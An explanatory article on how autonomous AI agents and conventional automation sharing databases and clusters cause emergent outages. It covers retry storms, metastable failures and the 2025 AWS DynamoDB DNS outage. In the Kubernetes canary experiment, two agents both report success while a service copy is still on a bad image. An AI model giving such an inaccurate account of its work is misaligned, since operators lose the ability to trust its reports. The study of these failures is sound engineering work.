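# Emergent failures when many autonomous AI agents act on shared infrastructure

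## What agents share, and how working parts can fail together

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to query databases, repair clusters of machines and edit code. Several agents often work on the same database, cluster or code at once, alongside older automation that does similar jobs. Sometimes their actions combine to cause an outage or corrupt data, even though each action was a reasonable response to what the agent had read. Engineers call such failures emergent because they result from the combination rather than from any single part.

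Consider a hypothetical online shop that keeps its orders in a database, with three copies sharing the queries. One night a backup slows one copy down. A reporting agent, halfway through the monthly sales figures, gets no answer in time and sends its query again, split into several smaller ones. A repair agent finds the slow copy failing its checks and restarts it. A cost-saving agent then switches off a second copy because it looked idle in load figures from ten minutes earlier, when the shop was quiet. The last copy now has to answer all the queries, including the repeated ones. Soon it fails its checks too, and the repair agent restarts it.

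In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro describes another, similar hypothetical night in which a performance agent, a cost agent and a routing agent bring down a database in two minutes.

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a smaller case with real agents on Kubernetes, widely used software that decides which programs run on which machines of a cluster. A faulty update had left three services on a bad image (the packaged copy of a program that the cluster runs). One agent had to find and repair every affected service. A second agent had to prepare a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of live traffic, by copying whatever image the service was using. The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed. The second agent read the service's image 4.5 seconds into the run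 and created the canary at 6.1 seconds, and the repair came at 8.2 seconds. The repair agent's closing check found the canary, but the agent classed it as outside the incident. Both agents reported success, although the canary was still on the bad image. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good image.

### What an agent can do to infrastructure

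*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from older automation by how they make decisions. An agent adapts to what it finds instead of following a set plan, so it can handle more variety but is often less reliable and harder to interpret.

The model receives a context, which is a text containing its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It writes a tool call, ordinary software executes the call, and the result is added to the context. As Lyu and colleagues point out, tool calls are the only way an agent can read or change anything outside itself, and a result stays in the context exactly as it arrived. If the setting behind it changes a minute later, the agent keeps reasoning from the old value until something makes it check again. A stale read is information that was true when an agent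 read it but has changed by the time the agent acts on it. The canary's bad image came from a value that went stale two seconds after the agent had used it, and the repair agent's list of services was stale before the agent made its first repair.

How much damage a tool call can do depends on the agent's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Azure SRE Agent (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running) can run nearly any command that an administrator could type into Azure's command-line tool. It can restart a web application, resize a virtual machine, change a configuration or assign a role to an account. Fixed rules block deletions and all commands to the store of passwords and keys. Otherwise, the agent is limited only by its account's rights. If it has the "Contributor" role on a group of resources, it can manage everything in that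 group.

The Azure agent can run in Review mode, where it proposes an action and waits for approval, or in Autonomous mode, where it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, yet the default for an incident response plan is Autonomous. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a comparable product, the AWS Ops Agent, which executes nothing on a customer's infrastructure until someone approves the exact operation. Approval is a safeguard against individual harmful actions, but a weaker one against harmful combinations of actions, because the person who approves a sensible restart may not know what another team's agent is about to do.

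### Capacity, state and control

Capacity is the amount of work a system can do per second with its processors, memory and connections. Agents can use a lot of it. *Serving Our AI Overlords* (2025) argues that a group of agents working on one task could send a database far more queries than any human could, and that many of these queries would be wasteful, serving only to orient the agents. Agents that share nothing but capacity can still slow each other to a halt, even if they read different tables for different departments.

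Mutable state is anything that several programs can read and change, such as rows in a table, files in a code repository or the settings of a cluster. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a basic failure in which two agents read the same text, each prepares a valid change, and one change silently overwrites the other. The system may run quickly and report no errors even though the result is wrong.

Control authority is the power to decide what runs, where, and in what configuration. In a cloud system, it sits in the control plane. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the term to network routers, where the control plane creates and distributes the rules for moving packets and the data plane moves packets according to them. To launch a virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical host with room, attaches network and storage, and sets up access rights. Once running, the machine belongs to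 the data plane. AWS deliberately keeps its data planes simpler than its control planes and regards them as statistically less likely to fail. An agent that repairs infrastructure therefore does much of its work through the more complicated control plane, using commands that can take a service down as well as restore it.

One action can involve all of these at once. Restarting a machine exercises control over it, removes its capacity while it is down, and may discard state held in memory.

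### The life of a request

Following one request introduces most of the terms used to describe overload. The program that sends the request sets a timeout, the longest it will wait for an answer. Without that limit, according to AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, waiting requests hold on to memory and connections until the server has none left. A request that arrives while the server is busy waits in a queue. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its reliability handbook, gives the example of a server that needs 100 milliseconds for each request and has a queue that holds ten requests for every worker. When the queue is full, a new request takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting.

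If a sender's timeout is one second and the server takes longer than that, the server finishes a request the sender has already abandoned. Goodput is the rate of useful work completed, excluding duplicated or abandoned work. In *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, the AWS engineer Marc Brooker describes a system that keeps completing requests at full speed after every client has stopped waiting. Its throughput looks excellent, but its goodput is zero.

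A sender whose request has timed out will often send it again, which is a retry. Retries rescue requests from brief faults, and they work well while faults are rare. AWS nonetheless calls them "selfish", because a client that retries takes more of the server's time to improve its own chances. When the fault is overload, the extra attempts make it worse. Overload then causes timeouts, timeouts cause retries, and retries add to the overload. This is a feedback loop, a chain of effects that returns to act on its own cause. (A thermostat is a feedback loop too, of the kind that damps a change; the dangerous ones amplify it.)

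Meanwhile, other software monitors the server. A health check tests whether a service can do its job, for instance by checking its database connections and available resources. Open Liberty's *Health checks for microservices* explains that an orchestrator such as Kubernetes can use the result to decide how to manage the service. Possible responses include a restart and failover, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as an automatic switch to a standby system when the active one fails. Health checks cannot always distinguish a broken server from a busy one. AWS's *Configure probes and load balancer health checks* warns that a badly configured check may terminate a program that has only a temporary problem. When a server is lost this way, the remaining servers have to handle its traffic.

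### Faults, cascades and metastable failures

A component fault stays where it began. A disk dies, the service that used it stops, and a new disk ends the matter.

A cascading failure spreads from one component to others that depend on it or take over its load. In Google's example, cluster A is handling 1,000 requests a second when cluster B fails, and B's traffic raises A's load to 1,200. That is more than A can handle, so its servers run short of resources, miss deadlines and crash, and A ends up completing well under 1,000 requests a second.

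A metastable failure is one that a system's own feedback sustains after the temporary event that triggered it has ended. Bronson and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its operator adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90 percent of the traffic, so together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. When the cache momentarily loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database and most time out. If the cache can refill only from answers that arrive in time, it stays nearly empty, and the overload continues even though nothing is still broken. Such failures arise from choices that make the system efficient under normal conditions, and Huang and colleagues stress that the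 root cause is not a specific bug or hardware fault.

The last two categories overlap. Google's chapter also describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Reducing traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because most servers are down and any that come back receive the full load. With a tenth of the servers healthy, traffic would have to drop to about 1,000. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) studies self-sustaining cascades of this kind.

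### Which actions collide

Retries compete for capacity. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that they can also corrupt state. If a payment succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries pays twice. The usual protection is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The paper finds that agent designers have not systematically adopted this protection.

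Agents can work against each other when they try to return a system to health through remediations such as restarts, failovers or rollbacks to an earlier version. In Vaccaro's hypothetical example, one agent moves jobs from an overloaded queue A to queue B, while another finds B overloaded and moves them back. He adds that an agent that comes across another agent's change cannot reliably tell whether it was a decision to respect or an error to repair. Human operators settle this by asking a colleague.

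Refactors (changes to the structure of code that should not change its behaviour) and configuration changes can conflict over shared state. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists a recurring failure in long-running software work in which the plan or underlying code changes after an agent has reasoned about it, leaving a valid review or approval out of date. This can happen even when agents write to different places. In the canary case, one agent changed existing services and the other only created a new one, but they collided because one read what the other was about to change.

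### How far conventional automation is a guide

Conventional automation has been retrying, restarting and reconfiguring for many years, and its operators have published what went wrong. Xu and Sun (2024) observe in *Cross-System Interaction Failures* that the reliability of a cloud system depends on the interactions between its subsystems as well as on each subsystem. The 2025 AWS outage arose from the timing between two automated systems that each worked correctly. Neither that kind of failure nor the loops described above require a language model. A database that can answer 300 requests a second will fail under 3,000, regardless of what sends them.

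The old incidents are good evidence that a mechanism exists, but they don't reliably indicate how often agents will trigger it. Any estimate of that frequency from conventional outages is an inference until someone measures it with agents, as Lyu and colleagues did for the canary.

Agents are much slower than database transactions. A transaction takes milliseconds, while an agent takes seconds to minutes to read, reason and write, according to Lyu and colleagues, so the data it read has far more time to go stale. Charapko, Demirbas and Vig (2026) add in *A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems* that an agent may keep a database connection or a lock while it waits for its model, so a few microseconds of database work can tie up the resource for seconds. They support their case with argument and simulation, not production data.

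Agents may also respond to the same symptom with a restart on one occasion and extra capacity on another, which Microsoft advertises as an advantage over scripts. But this variety means that nobody can test in advance every pair of actions that two agents might take. Charapko and colleagues argue that when an agent rewrites its database query at each retry, the retries look like new requests and slip past the filters that catch repeats. Some variety could help, though. AWS advises engineers to add jitter, a random delay, to retries and scheduled jobs so that clients do not all act at the same instant, and agents that take different times to decide may get some of that effect automatically. It is hard to say without measurements whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

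Agents from different teams may run on the same underlying model. Reid and colleagues warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models go wrong together on the same input. A second agent is then a poor check on the first. *Loop Engineering* reports that a reviewer agent with the same premise and context as the builder may simply restate the builder's conclusion. Identical clients in conventional systems also tend to act together, starting their scheduled jobs in the first seconds of a minute, but jitter (random delay) spreads those jobs out. Jitter would help much less if ten agents all took the same ambiguous alert as a reason to restart the same database.

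## Why an overload can outlast its cause

Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A background job on the same machine temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out and the clients send them again, so the server now receives 1,400 a second. When the background job ends, capacity returns to 1,000, and users still want only 700 answers a second. But the server can't answer 1,400 requests a second in time, so late answers cause more retries and the overload continues.

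Huang and colleagues opened the slides on their survey of metastable failures with this example. While the background job ran, the server fell short of demand by 100 requests a second. After the job ended, it fell short by 400, entirely because of retries.

### Stable, vulnerable and failed

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, by Bronson and colleagues, sets out a framework for such cases based on years of operating very large systems. It applies to open systems, where the server cannot control how much work arrives. Such a system can be in one of three states.

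In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover by itself from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, the load is higher. The system still works normally, but a strong enough trigger can push it into the third state, metastable failure, where the overload is permanent. A feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it there.

Huang and colleagues later put a number on the border between the stable and the vulnerable state:

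border = normal capacity ÷ (greatest growth in load × greatest loss of capacity)

Both terms in the brackets are factors by which the loop can worsen the overload. In the opening example, retries can double the load and capacity recovers fully, so the border is 1,000 ÷ 2, or 500 requests a second. Below 500, the server could handle even the doubled load once the background job had ended. At 700, it was vulnerable all along, although it had 30 percent of its capacity to spare. If clients may retry twice, the load can triple and the border drops to 333, and if retries are unlimited, no load is safe.

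Operators could avoid metastable failures by staying below the border, but few would pay for the spare capacity. The server in the example would have to stay half idle. In *It Is OK to Be Metastable*, Charapko (2024) argues that avoiding the vulnerable state isn't a real solution because some systems can't do it and others would need heavy overprovisioning. Operators also tend to add load when a cache or other improvement makes a system more efficient, and Bronson and colleagues warn that this moves the system further past the border.

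Retries can mislead the teams that add them in the same way. Brooker describes a team that reviews its error rate every week. After it adds retries, the error rate goes down and the service looks more reliable. But the retries also make a small outage more likely to grow into a retry storm, and the weekly error rate won't reflect that risk until a storm happens.

### Why the loop gets the blame

Bronson and colleagues call the sustaining loop the root cause of a metastable failure and treat the trigger as secondary. Many different triggers lead to the same failed state, so engineers who remove only one remain exposed to the rest until they break the loop. In the opening example, a burst of customers or a faulty update could have done the same damage as the background job.

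Huang and colleagues extended this part of the framework. A trigger can raise the load or lower the capacity, and so can the loop that follows, which gives four combinations. Retries are an example of a loop that raises the load. Huang and colleagues studied a loop that lowers capacity in a core service at Twitter, using the company's internal measurements.

Engineers there were running a peak load test. The extra requests lengthened the queue, and waiting requests take up memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory the program no longer needs. This left less processor time for requests, so they took longer and the queue grew further. The load peaked around minute 48 of the recording, and operators cut traffic at minutes 83 and 106. After the second cut, the load was more than 20 percent lower than at minute 40, before the peak, but the queue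 was more than 50 percent longer and the success rate was still falling. The success rate stayed too low until the operators restarted the service. The incident never became a public outage.

One can object to calling the loop the cause, since it also existed on all the days when nothing went wrong, and only the trigger set the bad day apart. An experiment by Huang and colleagues gives this objection some support. They ran three copies of MongoDB, a widely used database, under a steady load of about 6,200 successful requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then took processor time away from the main copy for a few seconds.

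| Processor time removed | Duration | Load | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | normal | recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | normal | does not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | normal | recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 30% lower | recovers |

In the run that failed, attempted requests peaked at around 20,000 a second while goodput fell by about 90 percent, to 600 a second. The researchers kept the workload going for 500 seconds to rule out a late recovery. The loop was the same in every run, but a difference of two percentage points of processor time, or of one second, determined whether the system recovered. Ending a trigger quickly can therefore prevent the failure. Calling the loop the "root cause" is best understood as advice about what to repair afterwards, and cases where engineers overlooked the loop support that advice well.

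Retries sustained an outage at Spotify in 2013. Afterwards, its engineers added detailed logging to the code that handled failing requests, to understand the load better. In a second outage that year, the logging made each retry take more work to process, which added to the overload.

Amazon's SimpleDB database failed in 2014 when its storage servers overloaded the locking service they had to contact to stay in the system. Their requests timed out, and after several retries the servers withdrew. The engineers concluded that the servers had given up too early and should keep retrying, which removes the limit on the retry loop. About a year later, storage nodes in another Amazon database, DynamoDB, caused a similar failure by repeatedly retrying their requests for membership data. The account doesn't establish that the earlier decision led to the later incident, but removing the retry limit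 would have made SimpleDB more vulnerable to this kind of failure too.

Brooker agrees that the loop deserves the attention, but he thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate how new the idea is. People in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems, and he had previously described part of the problem himself as bistability.

### What public incident reports show

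Bronson and colleagues said the pattern was common but gave no figures. To find some, Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies for a temporary trigger followed by a process that amplified the damage and outlasted the trigger. They also looked at how engineers ended each incident, because recovery from a metastable failure often requires load shedding, in which a system refuses or drops some of its requests.

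The search produced 21 failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. With the Twitter case, the survey covers 22 failures in 11 organizations.

Retries sustained the overload in more than half of the 21 public cases. Other feedback loops involved resource-intensive error handling, competition for locks, or servers that repeatedly had to elect a new leader. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' mistakes or hidden bugs. About 35 percent of the incidents involved a load spike, and 45 percent had more than one trigger. Recovery included load shedding in over half the cases.

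The paper gives a range of 1.5 to 73.53 hours for the outages, but its table also lists one of 1.15 hours and one of about ten minutes. Seven of the 18 incidents with a listed duration lasted between four and ten hours. The longest, at IBM, lasted more than three days.

In the survey, at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over about a decade were metastable failures. That is over a quarter, compared with 21 of the more than 600 reports overall. The two figures are compatible, since a failure that doesn't end by itself has more time to become a major one.

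Neither figure measures how often systems fail, because companies publish reports mostly about severe incidents, and many publish none. The Twitter failure, the only one Huang and colleagues could examine from the inside, was too mild for a public report, so their search would have missed it. Such a collection also excludes near misses.

The classification also depends on judgement. Huang and colleagues mark several incidents as only plausible because it is unclear from the reports whether a loop was involved. The ten-minute incident in a Cassandra database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of capacity fits their definition poorly, because the cluster recovered once the trigger had gone. They use the same incident elsewhere in their paper to illustrate the stable state.

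Later studies of public reports have had the same difficulty. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose cloud incidents, warns that reports vary in detail and terminology, and that labels from people outside the affected company may be subjective. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (2026) notes that AWS and Google Cloud do not disclose detailed root causes in their reports. Without those details, outsiders often cannot tell what prolonged an outage.

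The survey and the database experiment both concern conventional software, but the same mechanism has since been observed in servers that run language models. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a metastable collapse in vLLM, a widely used program for running these models, when clients resent calls that had timed out. The collapse occurred even though the server was notified that the clients had abandoned the earlier calls. The paper also cites a practitioner's load test in which retries after an eight-second timeout raised the load by 35 percent. These measurements involve clients that retry by a fixed rule and do not cover AI agents that decide for themselves how to retry.

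### A queue worked out by hand

Incident reports describe loops after the fact. To find one beforehand, an engineer needs a definition precise enough to test against a design. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses deadlock as its example. In a deadlock, programs wait for each other and none can proceed. Engineers can detect one by looking for a cycle in a diagram of what each program is waiting for.

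Their model leaves out what the requests are about and follows only the amount of work. Time passes in rounds. In their version of a retry storm, the server handles three requests a round and the queue holds at most ten. When more than four requests are waiting, some of them time out and the clients send copies, at most three in a round. Two equations describe the loop:

*waiting*(t) = *new*(t−1) + max(0, *waiting*(t−1) − 3) + *copies*(t−1), up to a limit of 10

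*copies*(t) = max(0, *waiting*(t−1) − 4), up to a limit of 3

The first equation adds new requests, requests left over from the previous round, and copies. The second equation counts one copy for every request above the threshold of four. Copies join the queue one round after they appear.

The table compares a burst of nine requests with a burst of ten. In both cases, the system starts empty and receives no requests after the burst.

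| Round | Burst of 9: waiting | Burst of 9: copies | Burst of 10: waiting | Burst of 10: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

After the burst of nine, the server handles three requests, leaving six in round 2. The queue of nine was five above the threshold, so the clients send three copies, the most the limit allows. By round 3, the server has handled three more requests and the three copies have arrived, so the queue is still six. Six is only two above the threshold, so the clients next send two copies. From then on, the server removes more requests than the clients add, and the queue is empty in round 7. In total, the server has handled 17 requests, made up of the nine originals and eight copies.

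In round 2, seven requests remain from the burst of ten, along with three copies. By round 3, the server has removed three requests and the copies have replaced them, so seven are waiting again. That is three above the threshold, which produces three more copies, and every later round repeats this one. The server works at full speed forever on copies of requests from a single burst, although nobody has sent anything new.

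Whether the system gets stuck can depend on when in a round the clients check for a timeout. The paper's equations, which the table follows, compare the whole queue with the threshold. But one sentence of explanation in the paper calculates the three copies as 10 − 3 − 4, which subtracts the requests already served before making the comparison. If the clients behaved that way, even the burst of ten would drain.

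Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable state by giving the same endless stream of input to two copies of the whole system, one starting in that state and one starting empty. The state is weakly metastable if the system can reach it from empty and some input stream makes the two outputs differ infinitely often. It is strongly metastable if, in addition, no finite series of further inputs can remove the effect.

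The queue of ten is strongly metastable because new requests can only add to it, and it does not empty even if none arrive. The same system also has a weakly metastable state, with four requests waiting. Suppose four requests arrive every second round and none arrive in between. If the queue starts empty, it alternates between four and one, and the clients never send a copy. If it starts with four requests waiting, it alternates between five and two, and the clients send one copy every second round. This extra work never stops, even though the average load of two requests a round is well within the server's capacity of three. Three rounds without new requests would clear the queue.

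The definition depends only on whether the outputs differ, so it doesn't separate good output from bad. In the strongly metastable case, the output is higher than it should be because the model counts every copy the server answers. An engineer who wants to measure harm still has to look at goodput.

### Why a cycle is needed, and why it isn't enough

Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove from this definition that a system with a metastable state must contain a feedback cycle, meaning that at least one quantity in its equations depends on its own earlier value, directly or through other quantities.

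Their proof supposes that no quantity depends on itself. One can then replace each quantity in the output's equation with that quantity's own equation until only inputs remain, which takes a finite number of steps. The output therefore depends only on the last *k* inputs, for some fixed *k*. If one copy of the system starts in the supposed metastable state, another starts empty, and both receive the same inputs, their outputs are identical after *k* rounds and stay so. But a metastable state requires outputs that differ infinitely often, so the state was not metastable.

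A cycle does not guarantee metastable states. Without its retries, the example is an ordinary queue, which still contains a cycle because the number of requests waiting now depends on the number waiting a round ago. Yet it has no metastable states. If two such queues, one longer than the other, receive the same requests, their outputs differ only in rounds when the server removes more requests from the longer queue. Each of those rounds shrinks the gap between the queues by at least one request. A finite gap can shrink only a finite number of times, so the outputs can't differ forever.

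A retry loop can be harmless after a burst if it returns fewer requests than the server removes. If the clients in the example could send at most two copies a round, they would return at most two requests for every three the server removed, and the queue after the burst of ten would go from 10 to 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 and then 0. A diagram of the system's connections can show that the loop exists, but it doesn't by itself show how much work goes round it.

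Farahbakhsh and colleagues therefore add a search procedure. For every state that the system can reach, it runs one copy of the system from that state and another from the empty state in parallel, and checks whether some repeating series of inputs keeps their outputs different. This is feasible for the small example, which has at most 176 states. They admit that a data centre is far beyond the toy systems they analysed, and that they don't yet know how best to derive a model from a real system.

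The researchers' equations suggest that engineers should look for more than load spikes. One example system goes wrong only when an input of five is followed by an input of four. Another oscillates, adding an extra burst to its output every second round. The researchers say they have observed oscillation in their own data centres. A cycle can also pass through several components that each stabilize on their own, which makes it a metastable fault.

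### A half-idle server that stays overloaded

The worked example has no randomness, while real requests arrive irregularly and take varying amounts of time. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) studies a small service under more realistic conditions. The service has one queue and one worker that handles ten requests a second on average. A single client normally sends five requests a second, waits up to five seconds for each answer, and retries up to five times. Isaacs and colleagues, most of them at AWS, chose this design because it is typical of control-plane services, which are often at the centre of large outages.

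In the simulation, the client sent its normal five requests a second for five minutes, 15 a second for ten minutes, and then five a second for half an hour. The researchers ran this twice, changing only the length of the queue. The service recovered during that last half hour when the queue had room for 35 requests, but not when it had room for 150.

Waiting time explains much of the difference. At ten requests a second, the last request in a queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds. The client gives up after five seconds, so answering that request adds nothing to goodput. In a queue of 35, the longest wait is about 3.5 seconds, so most requests that get into the queue still receive a useful answer. The longer queue turned fewer requests away, but it held requests that clients had already given up on.

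Before the surge, the service received five requests a second, half of what it could handle. By the formula of Huang and colleagues, five retries can multiply the load by six, so the service is in the stable state only below about 1.7 requests a second. Both versions of the service were above that threshold, yet the one with the short queue recovered. Recovery is guaranteed below the threshold, but above it the outcome depends on how much the retries actually multiply the load.

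Isaacs and colleagues had predicted both outcomes with a simpler mathematical model. It tracks two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried, and calculates how each combination is most likely to change. Both numbers tend to fall while they are small, but they tend to rise once the queue exceeds about 40 requests and at least 30 more are waiting to be retried. A service whose queue can hold only 35 requests can't reach that point.

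The model takes seconds to run and a simulation takes minutes, so the researchers use the model to choose the few configurations worth simulating. For a closer check, they run an emulation, which takes hours. It uses real AWS cloud machines and the communication software from AWS's production services, but instead of processing a request, the server sleeps for the time the request would have taken.

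Isaacs and colleagues present emulation results only for the queue of 150. These confirm the failure, with response times that remained high after the surge. The evidence for recovery with the shorter queue comes only from the model and the simulation. After the surge, the fraction of requests that were retries was 20 percent higher in the emulation than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. The simulation got the outcome right in the case they could compare, but it underestimated the retries, which sustain the failure. Isaacs and colleagues say that none of these methods has much practical value until a stress test on the actual service confirms the result.

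### How long "permanent" lasts

The overload after the burst of ten lasts forever because nothing in that model varies. In a system with random arrivals, the queue can eventually empty if arrivals happen to be sparse for long enough. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its version of the model, a full queue will drain with probability one. The paper calls a system metastable if it settles quickly into one of several groups of states, such as "nearly empty" or "nearly full", but takes much longer to move from one group to another. A recovery that takes days is of little use to the operators of a service.

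The main example is a server closer to its limit than the half-idle one. It can handle ten requests a second and receives 9.5, with a timeout of nine seconds and three retries. In a simulated run, a surge to 20 requests a second lasted 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the surge ended. A queue of 90 takes nine seconds to clear, so requests that join behind it time out before the server answers them. The calculated behaviour changes in roughly the same region. The direction of likely movement on the chart changes at a queue of about 65, and the expected recovery time starts to climb steeply at about 75.

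Without retries, the same server has no such turning point. A full queue stays full while requests arrive faster than the server handles them. Once they arrive more slowly, it empties in a time proportional to its length. Alvaro and colleagues suspect that this is partly why queueing theorists, who have studied the simple case thoroughly, have written so little about metastable failures.

They also calculated that reducing arrivals from 9.5 to 8 requests a second after the surge makes the queue likely to shrink from any length, and a simulated run recovered quickly. The necessary cut was about 16 percent in this case, but it depends on the timeout, the retries and the spare capacity. An engineer will seldom know the right size during an outage. Huang and colleagues found that engineers who don't understand the loop have trouble judging how much load to remove, which leads to long recoveries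 and more destructive steps such as restarting servers.

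## How failures spread between working services

Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on, lost its network address in the AWS region in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but problems in the region continued until the next afternoon because two more parts of the cloud failed after the database recovered. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes each stage.

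### How the address went missing

Before a program connects to DynamoDB, it looks up the database's name in DNS, the internet's directory, to get a numerical address. The address belongs to a load balancer, which spreads requests over the servers behind it. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and the list of them changes constantly as machines fail and new ones are added.

Two programs keep the list up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that sets how much traffic each should get. The Enactor applies the plan in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, so the work continues if one fails.

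Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained in a talk how the copies take turns (transcript in Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*). A copy must get a lock before it changes a name's records, so that the other copies can't write at the same time. If it fails to get the lock, it waits and tries again. Normally all three copies fail to get it about equally often, but that night one failed several times in a row and fell far behind.

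The Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force, but only once, before it starts working through DynamoDB's names. By the time the delayed copy reached the main name for the region, the result of that check was long out of date. This sequence is simplified, and its plan numbers are invented.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Up-to-date Enactor | Plan behind DynamoDB's name |
|---|---|---|---|
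| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 | | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for the lock | Installs plan 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Installs plan 110 | Begins deleting very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 110 | none |

The cleanup keeps old plans from piling up in Route 53. It selected plans by age and deleted plan 110, even though that plan was now in use. From 11:48 PM, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's address got a valid reply with no address in it.

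The next plan should have repaired the damage quickly, but it couldn't be installed. When an Enactor installs a plan, it also saves a pointer to the previous one so that operators can roll back. Route 53 accepts both changes or neither. The previous plan had been deleted, and the code couldn't handle a pointer to a missing plan, so every later update failed, whichever copy of the Enactor attempted it.

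### The defect and the interaction

According to Howard, Route 53 behaved normally throughout. The Enactor relied on an old check, deleted a plan that was in use and then could not recover from the deletion. Vaccaro's article in SiliconANGLE describes both systems as working correctly, which overstates how well the Enactor worked. AWS itself calls the cause a latent defect, a fault that stays harmless until particular circumstances expose it.

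After the outage, the engineers modeled the system in TLA+, a language for checking every possible order of events. The original design turned out to be correct, but the code had moved away from it in small details over the years, so a model made at the start would not have revealed the problem.

The defect could surface only if one copy was unusually late, the Planner produced many plans in the meantime, and another copy started its cleanup at just the wrong moment. Howard said that most of the new plans came from routine changes that could have waited, and that with fewer plans the defect would never have surfaced. The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five mechanisms that were involved, all intended to make the system more reliable: the multiple copies, the lock, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer.

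### Finding the fault and repairing it by hand

Gergely Orosz (2025), in *How AWS deals with a major outage*, interviewed Gavin McCullagh, an engineer who worked on the incident from start to finish. By coincidence, a network connection serving part of the region began losing data in the same minute as the outage started. AWS's automatic triage suggested a network problem, and the engineers concentrated on that until 12:26 AM, when a colleague pointed out that it couldn't explain everything. By 12:38 they had traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records. One alarm had pointed directly to the cause, but it was among hundreds that went off.

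The repair was also slow, because many of the team's tools needed a working Enactor and nobody had needed to overwrite these records by hand before. At 1:15 the engineers forced the correct addresses into AWS's internal network, which brought back several services and some of the tools they needed. By 2:25 they had restored the public address by stopping the automation, deleting the broken record and pointing a new one at a backup plan. Some customers had to wait until 2:40, because DNS servers along the way had stored the empty reply.

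All regions ran the same code, so AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide. The addresses then stayed unchanged, but DynamoDB could keep running because its engineers add capacity well before they need it. A fix was running in every region by 28 October.

### Servers waiting for a lease

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, broke down next. Its DropletWorkflow Manager program manages the physical servers ("droplets") on which those machines run. The program holds a lease on each server, a temporary record that the server is assigned to it, and renews the lease every few minutes by checking the server through a process that uses DynamoDB.

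While DynamoDB was unreachable, the checks failed and the leases ran out. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 won't start a new one on a server without a lease, so more and more servers became unavailable for new work.

At 2:25 AM the manager could reach DynamoDB again and began renewing leases across the region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before finishing, and the manager queued them again. It was fully occupied but made no progress, which AWS describes as congestive collapse. Retrying made sense for any single server, but the combined retries kept all of them waiting.

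AWS had no established procedure for this situation, so its engineers tried several remedies cautiously to avoid making things worse. At 4:14 they limited incoming requests and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and at 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB's recovery, every server had a lease again.

The lease problem had also delayed hours of changes to network settings, which each new virtual machine needs before it can communicate. By 6:21 AM, Network Manager, the system that distributes these settings, was falling behind as it worked through the backlog. Customers could start machines again, but some of the machines had no working connection. Engineers reduced the load, and distribution times returned to normal at 10:36 AM. The engineers lifted the last limits on EC2 at 1:50 PM.

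AWS promised new tests of the manager's recovery to add to its existing large-scale tests. It also said that EC2's data distribution systems would start accepting less work as their queues grew.

### Health checks that took away good capacity

The late network settings caused the third breakdown. AWS's Network Load Balancer has a separate system that tests its machines and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail. From 5:30 AM, this system brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancer and the servers were healthy. Because the next check might succeed, the system kept removing capacity and putting it back.

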